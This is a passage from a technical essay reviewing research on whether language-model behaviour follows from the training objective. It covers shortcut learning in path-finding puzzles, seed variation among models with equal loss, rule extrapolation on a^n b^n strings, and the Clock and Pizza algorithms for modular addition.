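1. To predict 2, the network has 8 in its input and only has to find the link that starts at 8. To predict 7, it finds the link that starts at 2. It can ignore the goal completely. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.
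2. The network learns this lookup quickly. The later nodes then add almost nothing to the loss, so they stop teaching it anything.
3. Only the first choice remains, between 8, 9 and 5. To get it right, the network must trace the whole path back from the goal, and a partly correct trace does no better than a guess. If each of four steps could be any of 10 operations, there are 10,000 combinations to search and only one of them lowers the loss.
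4. The network memorizes the first choice for each training puzzle. On a new puzzle, it picks a path at random and follows it to the end.

They trained on 200,000 puzzles and tested on new ones of the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2 large, an older pretrained language model:

| Paths | Nodes per path, with the center | Chance | Standard training | Teacherless training | Answer reversed |
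|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

A small Transformer and a Mamba network, which has a different architecture, also did no better than chance with standard training. To check for the shortcut, the researchers gave the networks a random first node. On all graphs except those with 20 paths, the networks followed that node's path to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

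This failure is large enough to show in the average loss. A network that can't identify the right path has an expected loss on the first choice of at least 0.69 nats with two paths and at least 1.61 with five, where the minimum is zero. Yet the networks answered the training puzzles perfectly. They had come close to minimizing the empirical loss with a solution that was useless for new puzzles.

Teacherless training keeps the same targets but replaces the answer in the network's input with a row of identical dummy tokens, so the network can no longer look up the next link from the previous node. GPT-2 large then learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked backward until it could also predict the first choice. But the method is unreliable. In the two rows with 0.0%, the network couldn't fit even the training puzzles. The small Transformer succeeded only on the easiest graph, and Mamba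 succeeded on none.

The reversed answers are better evidence that the network has enough capacity. Training is still ordinary next-token prediction, but the answer starts at the goal, so each step needs only a single lookup. The network can perform every operation in the solution, but when it is trained on answers in the usual order, it never learns to chain those operations together before it writes the first node.

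### What later experiments changed

Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed next-token training itself, but later work gives better support for the failure than for this explanation. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the chance-level results, as did Frydenlund's 2024 experiments, in which none of 11 runs succeeded at any size he tried, from two to five paths. He then asked the network for only the first node, which removes the shortcut, and it still failed. Bachmann and Nagarajan got the same result. They take it to mean that the first node alone gives the network too little to learn from, and that the shortcut does harm by taking away what the network could have learned from the rest of the answer.

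Lack of data can't be the whole explanation. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, generated 100 million new puzzles during training, and the standard setup still failed, even on graphs with nine nodes. The amount of data does affect how well the proposed remedies work. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) attributes some differences between published results to whether researchers used fresh puzzles or the original fixed set of 200,000.

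The same 2025 work by Frydenlund is also the main challenge to the original diagnosis. He kept teacher forcing but randomly hid or replaced some of the answer tokens in the network's input. Networks could then learn the puzzle, though they struggled as the paths became longer and more numerous. When the previous node is missing, the network has to trace two or three links to find the next one, which is practice for tracing the full path. He calls the claim that the standard approach is insufficient "unfounded, or at least extremely limited".

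Changing the order of the links helped too. In his earlier experiments, every run succeeded when the links of each path stayed together in order and the question came first. He later pointed out that this version can be solved trivially by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal.

Training a network to predict several tokens ahead seems to help, but not always. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) used a tree-shaped puzzle in which the shortcut doesn't work. A network trained on next-token prediction began to learn the puzzle, and one trained on multi-token prediction did better. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), however, multi-token prediction failed on graphs with five paths of length five. Only a network trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear reached perfect accuracy.

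The inference from "the minimizer solves it" to "the trained model will solve it" still fails, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute it, and several groups have now found the same one. The wider claim that next-token training can't teach planning has much weaker support. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text generation has this problem. They conjecture that a model trained on novels would write arbitrary plot twists and then force a resolution, but they have not tested this. They also expect that training on worked steps before the answer would avoid the failure.

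### When the direction of the pressure is enough

Supporters of teleological analysis can reply that a prediction often requires knowing only the direction in which training pushes a model, not where the model ends up. In the cipher example, the odds for the wrong sentence are its relative prior multiplied by the leak, so for any leak above zero, a mistake is more likely when the wrong sentence is more common. We can predict that improbable sentences will be harder without knowing the size of the leak, provided that the leak doesn't shrink as the wrong sentence becomes more common and that the model's accuracy isn't already 0% or 100%.

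This reply works for the claims that McCoy and colleagues make, which compare two conditions within one model. The main effects had the same direction in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including when the prompt contained solved examples. But the reply can't be used to predict how large an effect will be or whether a particular model will fail. It also assumes that training can find the behavior that lowers the loss. In the path puzzle, predicting the correct first node clearly lowers the loss, but the networks still didn't learn to find that node.

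A more ambitious reply is to include the system's limits in the problem. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis to do this for people. The researcher describes the problem, as in Anderson's rational analysis, then lists the operations the mind can perform and how much time or effort each takes. The prediction is the strategy that best balances accuracy against time and effort. For example, people who start an estimate from an arbitrary number tend to adjust too little. This can be rational, because each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the last.

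For a neural network, the relevant limits include what gradient descent can learn from a realistic amount of data. An experiment in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this limit can matter. Networks had to multiply a list of values, each either 1 or −1. The training data mixed short answers, which gave only the final product, with long answers, which gave the running product after each value. Even a shallow Transformer has the capacity to compute the product in one step, but earlier research suggests that networks need an impractical number of examples to learn this. They easily learn to write out the running product.

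The exact minimizer would always be right, because every answer in the training distribution is right. Now suppose that, under the limit, the network learns the long answers but can only guess the short ones. Let p be the share of long answers. A long answer begins by repeating the first value in the list. A short answer is only the product, and the network assigns a probability of one half to the product equaling that first value. The first value therefore gets a probability of p + (1 − p)/2, and greedy decoding chooses it. The network can then continue with the running product, which has a weight of p, or stop, which has a weight of (1 − p)/2, so it continues only if p is greater than one third. Below that, it stops after one token and is right half the time.

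Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this threshold holds for a simplified model and found about the same threshold in Transformers. When a quarter of the answers were long and the lists had 50 values, greedy accuracy was still about 50% after more than 10 million training sequences. The objective and the data would not have been enough to predict this, but adding one assumption about learning gives the right number.

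They then rewarded the networks for correct final answers. Long answers were correct more often, so this training made them more common, and accuracy rose to 100% with a tiny fraction of the examples used in earlier training. McCoy and colleagues had conjectured that later training stages have less influence because they are much shorter than pretraining. Here a short stage changed the behavior completely, though mostly by favoring a method the networks had already learned.

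The added limit is convincing here because researchers had evidence for it before the experiment. It would be less convincing if someone had added it afterwards to explain a failed prediction. With the path puzzle, an analyst would have needed to know in advance that hiding a few tokens or reordering the links determines success or failure. Resource-rational analysis still assumes that the system makes the best use of the resources it has, and gradient descent doesn't guarantee that.

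Biologists had a similar argument long before language models. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized colleagues who divided an organism into traits and explained each one as the best solution to some problem. They complained that when one such explanation failed, its supporters replaced it with another of the same kind. The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces between the arches that support the domes of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome on round arches leaves such spaces, but the mosaics at St Mark's fit them so well that they look like the purpose of the design. Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits are similarly by-products of how a body is built and develops.

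The Pythia models' predictions for a string don't depend on where it begins in the window, which may be a trait of this kind. The literal training loss doesn't require this trait, and a network loses it after training for long enough on very little text. Izzo trained a network for 1,000 steps on only two batches, and it then matched the frequencies at the window starts far better than those at other positions. The trait helps with prediction on new text, so it would be easy to cite that afterwards as the reason for it. Researchers could test that explanation by keeping the loss and the text the same, changing the architecture or the optimizer, and seeing whether the trait comes back.

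## The objection that models with equal loss can behave differently

Even if training always reached the lowest possible loss, predictions from the objective could still fail, because models that share the lowest loss can behave differently. Reizinger and colleagues argue that large language models are close to this situation, which they call the saturation regime, where models have reached the lowest possible loss on test data. In that regime, someone who knows only the objective and the data can't tell which of these models training will produce.

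### Completions that never affect the loss

The loss weights each context by its probability, so a prompt that never occurs in the training distribution adds nothing to it. The same result follows from comparing whole texts instead of single tokens. Over whole texts x, the KL divergence from the true distribution p to the model q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

Every text that starts with a zero-probability prompt also has zero probability, so its term in the sum is zero. The model's probabilities for what comes after the prompt appear only in these terms, so they can take any values without changing the sum.

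A network computes next-token probabilities for any prompt, even one to which it assigns zero probability. Two models can therefore assign the same probability to every possible text and still continue such a prompt differently.

Reizinger and colleagues present this as a well-known fact about probability models. They add cases where it matters for language models, including an experiment with trained networks.

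### Strings of a's and b's

They trained small Transformers on strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". Two rules define these strings:

- Rule 1: the numbers of a's and b's are equal.
- Rule 2: an a never follows a b.

The prompt "aaab" can still become a correct string if the network adds "bb". The prompt "abaa" already breaks Rule 2, and nothing added to it can repair it, so it has zero probability in the training distribution. A network given "abaa" might add "bb", which gives three of each letter and satisfies Rule 1, or it might stop at once or add twenty more a's, and the loss is the same in every case.

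The researchers tested the networks on all 256 possible eight-letter prompts. Only five can become correct strings, which leaves 251 outside the support. They ran the training 20 times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial parameter values. On average, the networks completed 43.7% of the 251 prompts in line with Rule 1.

The researchers then trained two comparison groups of networks with an additional loss on completions of prompts outside the support. The completed strings in this extra data always had one letter too many of one kind for the "adversarial" networks, and equal numbers of each kind for the "oracle" networks. The additional loss covered only the completions, so the networks did not learn to produce the prompts.

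| Training | Loss on correct strings (nats) | Completions that satisfy Rule 1 | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9% to 62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% in every run |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4% to 100% |

A network that always stopped immediately would score 27.5%, because 69 of the 251 prompts already contain four of each letter. Reizinger and colleagues compare the 43.7% with a chance level of zero, which is what a network scores before training. Ordinary training did produce a tendency to follow Rule 1, but a weaker one than that comparison suggests.

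The comparison groups show that Transformers with nearly the same loss can follow Rule 1 almost always or never. Getting those networks took special training data, so they don't show that anyone would get one by accident. The 20 ordinary runs are better evidence about accidental differences, because they had the same architecture, data and loss function, and the best run still followed Rule 1 almost twice as often as the worst.

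### The same strings with other architectures

The three losses in the table are not quite equal, and the networks with the lowest loss also followed Rule 1 most often. However, a follow-up by some of the same researchers makes it unlikely that loss tracks rule-following. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained several architectures on the same strings, with five runs each. The LSTM and the xLSTM are recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory of it.

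| Architecture | Lowest test loss (nats) | Completions that satisfy Rule 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.019 | 30% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 38% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 44% |
| Transformer | 0.022 | 66% |

Here the Transformer had the highest loss and followed Rule 1 most often. Mamba did barely better than a network that always stops immediately. These percentages are each run's best at any point in training, so they can't be compared with the earlier 43.7%.

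The contrast was even clearer in a second language, whose strings consist of correctly paired and nested parentheses and square brackets. On prompts from the training distribution, the LSTM (loss 0.266) handled the square brackets correctly 96% of the time and the Transformer (loss 0.273) 97%. Mészáros and colleagues then used prompts that began with a closing parenthesis, an error no completion can fix. The LSTM's accuracy on the square brackets fell to 54%, while the Transformer's was 98%.

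The Transformer didn't always do best. The LSTM did better in two languages that require an even number of a's, but there the Transformer also failed on prompts from the training distribution, so the comparison is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs. No architecture was best on every language. To predict what a network will do after "abaa", we would need to know its architecture as well as the loss and the data, and even then the seed makes a considerable difference. Why ordinary training favors Rule 1 at all is a question about inductive bias.

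### Contexts that are rare but possible

Unlike strings of a's and b's, web text contains typing errors, jokes and random characters, so perhaps no prompt has a probability of exactly zero. If every text has positive probability, the minimizer is unique and the proof above no longer applies.

Rare contexts have almost no influence on the average loss, so two models with nearly equal loss can behave very differently in them. Suppose two models give identical probabilities except in one in a million contexts, where their losses differ by 10 nats. In those contexts, if one model gives the correct token a probability of 90%, the other gives it about 0.004%. Their average losses differ by only 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 nats.

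A test set of a million tokens would contain one of these contexts on average, and more than a third of such test sets would contain none. The difference in loss would also be too small to detect amid ordinary variation between runs. In the experiment with a's and b's, the losses of the 20 ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 0.0011 nats, about 100 times the difference.

Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the model's parameters. Given "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American" and another name, for instance, a model with this ability would continue with a nationality. They build on a simplified theory of text by Xie and colleagues (2022), in which a hidden concept, such as nationality, governs each document. Xie and colleagues had proved that a predictor that matches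 the distribution of these documents gives the right answer once the prompt contains enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues show that a predictor can come as close as we like to matching it and still give the wrong answer. Their construction works like this:

1. Start with the distribution p, which does learn in context. Copy it to make a second distribution q, but allow q to differ on texts that have the form of a prompt with n examples.
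2. In those texts, make the probabilities of the two likeliest answers almost equal, with the wrong one slightly ahead. If p gives the right answer 80% and the runner-up 10%, q gives each about 45%. Greedy decoding now returns the wrong answer.
3. This change adds about 0.31 nats to the expected loss on the answer. Whatever the original probabilities, it adds at most about 0.69 nats, the natural logarithm of 2. The KL divergence over all texts is therefore at most 0.69 times the probability that a text has this form.
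4. A prompt with n examples needs a separator after each one. In the theory, the probability of a separator at the required place is always below some constant c, which is less than 1. The probability of n separators in the right places is then at most c multiplied by itself n times.

If c is 0.5 and the prompt has 20 examples, the probability is below one in a million and the KL divergence is below 0.0000007 nats. Longer prompts make the divergence smaller. For any positive gap in the loss, there is a prompt length at which a model within that gap fails to learn in context.

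The proof doesn't describe a model that anyone has trained. Each prompt length needs its own q, which fails only on prompts of that form and behaves like p everywhere else. A real network would have to learn this exception, and nothing in ordinary training would push it to. Real text also contains many lists and worked examples, so learning from them may lower the loss more than it does in the simplified theory. Reizinger and colleagues accept that large language models learn in context, but they reject the explanation that a model must have this ability because its loss is low.

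### Training the same model many times

These arguments show that models with equal loss can behave differently. To find out how often they do in practice, researchers train the same model repeatedly with different random seeds and compare the results.

R. Thomas McCoy, who later led the cipher experiments, co-wrote an early study of this kind, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). The researchers took BERT, an older language model that learned by filling in missing words, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They did this 100 times from the same copy of BERT, changing only the order of the examples and the initial parameters of the small output layer.

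On new examples from the same source as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of these examples. A second test used sentence pairs that require attention to grammar. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

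In the training data, a sentence that uses the same words as another usually follows from it. A model can therefore do well by checking for shared words, and only unusual examples reveal that it ignores word order. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, which found that the models that handled these examples well were in different basins of the loss landscape from those that handled them poorly, though the loss in these basins was about the same.

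The models were fairly consistent on five of the grammar test's six main categories of examples. Practically all of the models failed on passive sentences. Changing the seed therefore changed some kinds of behavior a lot and others hardly at all, and the test scores did not indicate which.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in image recognition, medical prediction and language. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of training data on which a model needs a shortcut to get the best score. In that case every run should learn the shortcut, so if only some runs learn it, models must be able to score about equally well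 without it.

The researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the resulting models all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers measured how far each model relied on gender stereotypes by correlating its preferences with the share of women in each occupation. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and did not noticeably rise or fall with test scores. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so part of the variation arose before fine-tuning.

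The five pretrained copies also differed on a direct test of stereotypes. Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the scores of the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data. The copies varied more in how often they preferred stereotyped completions than in how well they told sensible completions from nonsense. D'Amour and colleagues point out that telling sensible completions from nonsense is closer to what the models were trained to do.

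These studies measured accuracy rather than loss, and they tested models that fill in blanks or classify sentences rather than models that continue a text. They show that the problem exists, but we would need to pretrain next-token predictors repeatedly to learn how much it affects them.

### When language models agree with each other

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, made this possible by extending the Pythia family to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differ in their initial parameters and in the order and grouping of the training text. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was very similar from run to run. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had sudden jumps in their loss during training.

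Individual answers were less consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. On two sets of science questions, kappa was only about 0.5 at the end of training, so models with nearly the same score often got different questions wrong. But these small models make many mistakes, and stronger models would have less room to disagree.

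Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of next-token probabilities in five of the ten runs at each size. They calculated the KL divergence between pairs of runs at 4,662 positions in held-out text and found four phases:

| Training steps | What the predictions look like | How the runs compare |
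|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost the same probability for every token | Hardly any change |
| 16 to 256 | Close to the overall frequency of each token | Quickly become more alike |
| 256 to 2,000 | Begin to depend on the context | Quickly become less alike |
| After 2,000 | Make better use of long contexts | Slowly become more alike |

The third phase is surprising because the loss falls throughout. Each run gets closer to the true distribution while the runs get further from one another. For example, suppose there are four possible words and A is always correct. At first, two models both give each word 25%. Their loss is 1.39 nats, and the divergence between them is zero. Later, both give A 50%, but one puts 40% on B and the other puts 40% on C, with 5% on each remaining word. Their loss has halved to 0.69 nats, but the divergence between them has risen to 0.73 because they now favor different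 wrong words.

In the last phase, runs of larger models converged faster than runs of smaller ones. Runs of the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. The runs largely agreed when the next token was common or a function word such as "the" or "of", but when it was rare, they ended up further apart than before training.

This last comparison is less serious than it sounds, because untrained models agree only in giving every token almost the same probability. All these positions also come from ordinary text, where the population minimizer is unique, so two models that reached it would agree. The disagreement therefore doesn't prove underdetermination in the strict sense, and part of what Fehlauer and colleagues measured must be the distance between small models and the minimum. Izzo's comparison of Pythia runs fits this, since his larger models were closer to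 each other than his smallest ones were. If the trend continues, much larger models should differ less on ordinary text. The seed studies can't confirm this because they stop at 410 million parameters, as repeated pretraining is expensive.

### Evidence that training leads to the same place

The best evidence against this objection comes from *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025). The paper covers over 1,400 saved versions of language models from different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and each was trained on one of two corpora. Some were Transformers, and others used Mamba or RWKV, a modern recurrent network.

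For each model, they recorded the log-probability that it gave to particular words in natural English sentences. They then tried to predict these values from three simple quantities:

- how common the word is;
- how often it follows the previous four words in a large corpus;
- how close its meaning is to that of the words before it.

All the models developed in much the same way. Their predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then of word pairs, and then of longer and longer sequences. At their best, the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main, and perhaps decisive, cause of this shared development. If so, an analyst could predict a good deal about a model without knowing its architecture or seed, as supporters of teleological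 analysis hope.

However, the fit reached 98% only early in training, when the models relied most on word frequency, and then fell sharply. It stayed at 50% or more for the rest of training, but that leaves up to half of the variance unexplained in the largest models. Those models were also the most capable by then, and the unexplained variance may reflect what makes them capable.

A more direct comparison used three architectures, with six seeds each. For each seed, all three received the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93. That is high for such different designs, though the models had fewer than 170 million parameters and trained for only 4,000 steps.

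### How both findings can be true

The results conflict partly because the studies used different measurements. Michaelov and colleagues correlated models' probabilities for one word per sentence, and a correlation shows only whether two models' values rise and fall together. Fehlauer and colleagues note that two models that use only word frequencies, at different temperatures, would have a correlation near one even though their probabilities differ. They used KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens and so detects disagreements that a correlation misses.

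The timing is also similar in the two studies. The runs in the seed study became more alike as their predictions approached plain word frequencies, and word frequency explains most of the variance in the other study at its peak. The differences between runs grew when the models began to use context.

The more important reason is that the loss constrains common inputs much more tightly than rare ones. Because KL divergence is never negative, no group of contexts can contribute more than a model's total excess loss, its distance above the minimum. For any group of contexts,

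average KL divergence in the group ≤ excess loss / total probability of the group.

Suppose two models are both within 0.01 nats of the minimum loss. In a group that makes up half of all contexts, each model's average KL divergence from the true distribution is at most 0.02 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, each model's average total variation distance from the true distribution is then at most 0.1, so the average distance between the two models is at most 0.2. In a group that makes up one in a million contexts, the limit on the average KL divergence is 10,000 nats, which allows almost any difference between the models.

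"Common" here can describe a kind of text rather than an exact string. Michaelov and colleagues chose sentences that did not occur in the training data, but they were ordinary sentences, and the words tested were single tokens. Text of this kind makes up a large share of the training distribution, so models with low loss have to handle most of it in much the same way. The models differed widely on the sentences with subject and object swapped and on the prompts that break Rule 2, which are kinds of text with little or no probability in that distribution.

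Fehlauer and colleagues found the most disagreement on rare next words. This case is less extreme than a prompt outside the support, because rare words do occur in training and affect the loss. But each contributes little, and a small model may never learn to predict them well. More training and larger models could reduce that disagreement, but would not necessarily reduce disagreement on prompts outside the support, where the models' predictions do not affect the loss.

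That models with equal loss can behave differently affects how far we can generalize from a test. If one model handles ordinary English in a certain way, another model with a similar loss and similar training text probably does too. But a result on unusual inputs may hold only for that training run. For stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose a specific weakness, D'Amour and colleagues recommend treating each result as a statement about one trained model, and testing models trained from several seeds before making claims about an architecture or a training method.

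## The objection that one function can be computed by many algorithms

A network that has stored the square root of 4 and one that can calculate it may have the same loss, but asking both for the square root of an unusual number would tell them apart. Two models can also use different algorithms and still give the same output as each other for every input, in which case no test question would distinguish them.

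If two models give the same output for every possible input and nobody modifies them, a difference between their algorithms doesn't affect their behavior. It can affect their behavior if their outputs match only on the tested inputs, or if developers train the models further. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to infer a model's internal workings from its training objective.

### Two ways to add on a circle

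In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 59, in which sums wrap around after 58 as hours wrap around after 12. They describe two algorithms that get every answer right. Both start by placing the numbers at equal intervals around a circle, so an ordinary clock face, with 30 degrees between hours, can show how they work.

The Clock algorithm adds angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300 degrees and 90 degrees to get 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and adding angles in this form requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

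The Pizza algorithm averages the two positions instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on a line through the center of the clock at 15 degrees. The midpoint between 12 and 1 lies on the same line, and so does the midpoint between 8 and 5, on the other side of the center. All these pairs have the answer 1. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices. The network finds the slice that contains the midpoint using absolute values but no multiplication.

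Opposite numbers are a problem for the Pizza algorithm. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, but the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The formulas for the score of each candidate answer c show the effect:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

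Here w is 2πk/59, and the whole number k sets how the numbers are spaced around the circle. The factor the formulas share is largest when c is correct, so both algorithms give the same answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite positions on the circle. When k = 1 and a and b differ by 29, it is only 0.027.

Trained networks make up for this by using several circles with different spacings. Zhong and colleagues found that a Pizza network was 91.4% accurate with three circles but only 32.8% accurate when reduced to one. A Clock network with three circles was 100% accurate.

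The two networks therefore don't compute exactly the same function. They give the same answers, but the Pizza network's scores depend much more on the distance between the two numbers. An accuracy test wouldn't detect this difference, but comparing the networks' probabilities could.

The strength of attention, a small design choice, largely determined which algorithm a network learned. Attention is the part of a Transformer that sets how much each position draws on other positions. Zhong and colleagues varied its strength from zero, where every position had the same fixed weight, to the standard amount. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. The researchers attribute this pattern to attention's ability to multiply values and the other layers' ability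 to easily compute absolute values.

Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer Transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was at most 12%. The researchers did not explain most of these other solutions.

### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the two kinds of network use different algorithms. They downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined the first layer of neurons after attention, where the algorithms should differ. In a Clock network, the activity of these neurons should form a circle, with one point for each sum. They found a filled disc in both networks, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. Results for the two designs were also almost identical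 across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

A third design passed the two numbers to the neurons side by side instead of combining them first, and the neurons' activity formed a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut). The researchers still place this design in the same family, because flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc.

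Some of the same researchers had already argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), that the networks share an algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several circles together pick out one. They liken this to a standard search procedure that programmers can build with different data structures.

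The number of algorithms therefore depends partly on how much detail the description includes. A shared abstract algorithm helps explain why networks need several circles, but we couldn't use it to predict that removing circles damages one network more than another. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues give good evidence that the early layers are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought. But Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the final scores depend on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The result was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network, and this difference is compatible with a shared abstract algorithm.

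### Many attention patterns for matching brackets

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied Dyck languages, which consist of nested brackets like those Mészáros and colleagues used. A programmer would normally handle these with a stack, a list of the brackets that still need closing, with the latest on top. Earlier researchers had found attention patterns that resembled a stack, in which each position attends mainly to the last unmatched open bracket.

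Wen and colleagues prove that many other attention patterns work equally well. They consider two-layer Transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Under some technical conditions, optimal prediction at every length requires each matched pair to cancel out in the second layer. After "[()", for instance, the round brackets cancel, so "[" is the only bracket left to close. Many attention patterns allow this cancellation, and even a network that gives every earlier token equal attention can generate correct strings of any length. Trained networks with fixed, equal attention were over 99% accurate.

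The researchers then trained networks in the ordinary way on strings of fewer than 28 tokens, with two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. Across 40 random initializations, the average squared difference between two attention patterns was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the researchers fixed what the first layer could pass on, the difference fell to 0.24.

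Different attention patterns don't prove that the networks use different algorithms, since they could all rely on matched pairs canceling out. The result is stronger evidence against inferring an algorithm from one component. The theorems also use squared-error loss, while the experiments used cross-entropy.

One internal difference did help to predict behavior. On strings of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times the training length, networks whose matched pairs canceled less completely tended to make more mistakes, and an extra training term that encouraged canceling improved accuracy. Someone who looked only at short strings would have had no reason to expect such differences.

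### Equal loss and unequal usefulness

Developers often take a language model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, and reuse them for a new task. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether models with the same loss have equally useful representations.

They needed text with a known entropy, so that they could tell when a model had reached the lowest possible loss. They generated it in three ways:

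- a random grammar that builds sentences as branching trees;
- a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and produces a token from each;
- OPT, an existing language model, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens.

The lowest possible losses were 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865. The researchers trained Transformers with 2 million to 730 million parameters on the grammar and OPT text, and recurrent networks on the Markov text. All the models learned to fill in masked tokens rather than predict the next one. To measure usefulness, the researchers mostly used linear probing, which means they froze each model and trained a simple output layer on its representations. On the grammar text, for example, the new task was to identify hidden parts of a sentence's tree.

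They found three ways to get models with almost equal loss but different accuracy. One was to keep training after the loss had stopped falling, which continued to raise accuracy. Another was to use a larger model. At about the same loss, larger models were more accurate by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text.

The third was adversarial training, with an additional objective designed to make the representations less useful while keeping the loss low. This table compares Transformers with 235 million parameters on two of the grammar tasks:

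| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is an imaginary model whose representation of a sentence is the list of correct probabilities for each token. A big enough Transformer could implement it. It has the lowest possible loss, but its representations were the least useful for the new tasks. This counts against an assumption in Saunshi and colleagues' theory that a simple output layer can solve the new tasks from the correct probabilities alone. The normally trained network's representations contained something useful that the loss did not require.

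Nobody knows how far this applies to real language models. Liu and colleagues say that reaching the saturation regime on large real corpora is currently too expensive. When a model's loss is well above the minimum, lowering it usually improves performance on other tasks. The adversarial model and the look-up table are artificial, so results from longer training and larger models are better evidence about what happens in practice.

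### Why training might prefer flat solutions

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to its parameters barely raise the loss. They measure flatness with the trace of the Hessian, which sums the loss's curvature along each parameter, so a lower trace means a flatter solution.

They prove that gradient descent on random batches, known as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), drifts toward flatter solutions after it reaches the lowest loss:

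1. Because of the text's entropy, each batch still pushes the parameters in some direction, although the pushes average out to zero.
2. The pushes vary most in the directions where the loss curves most. More precisely, the covariance of the gradients equals the Hessian.
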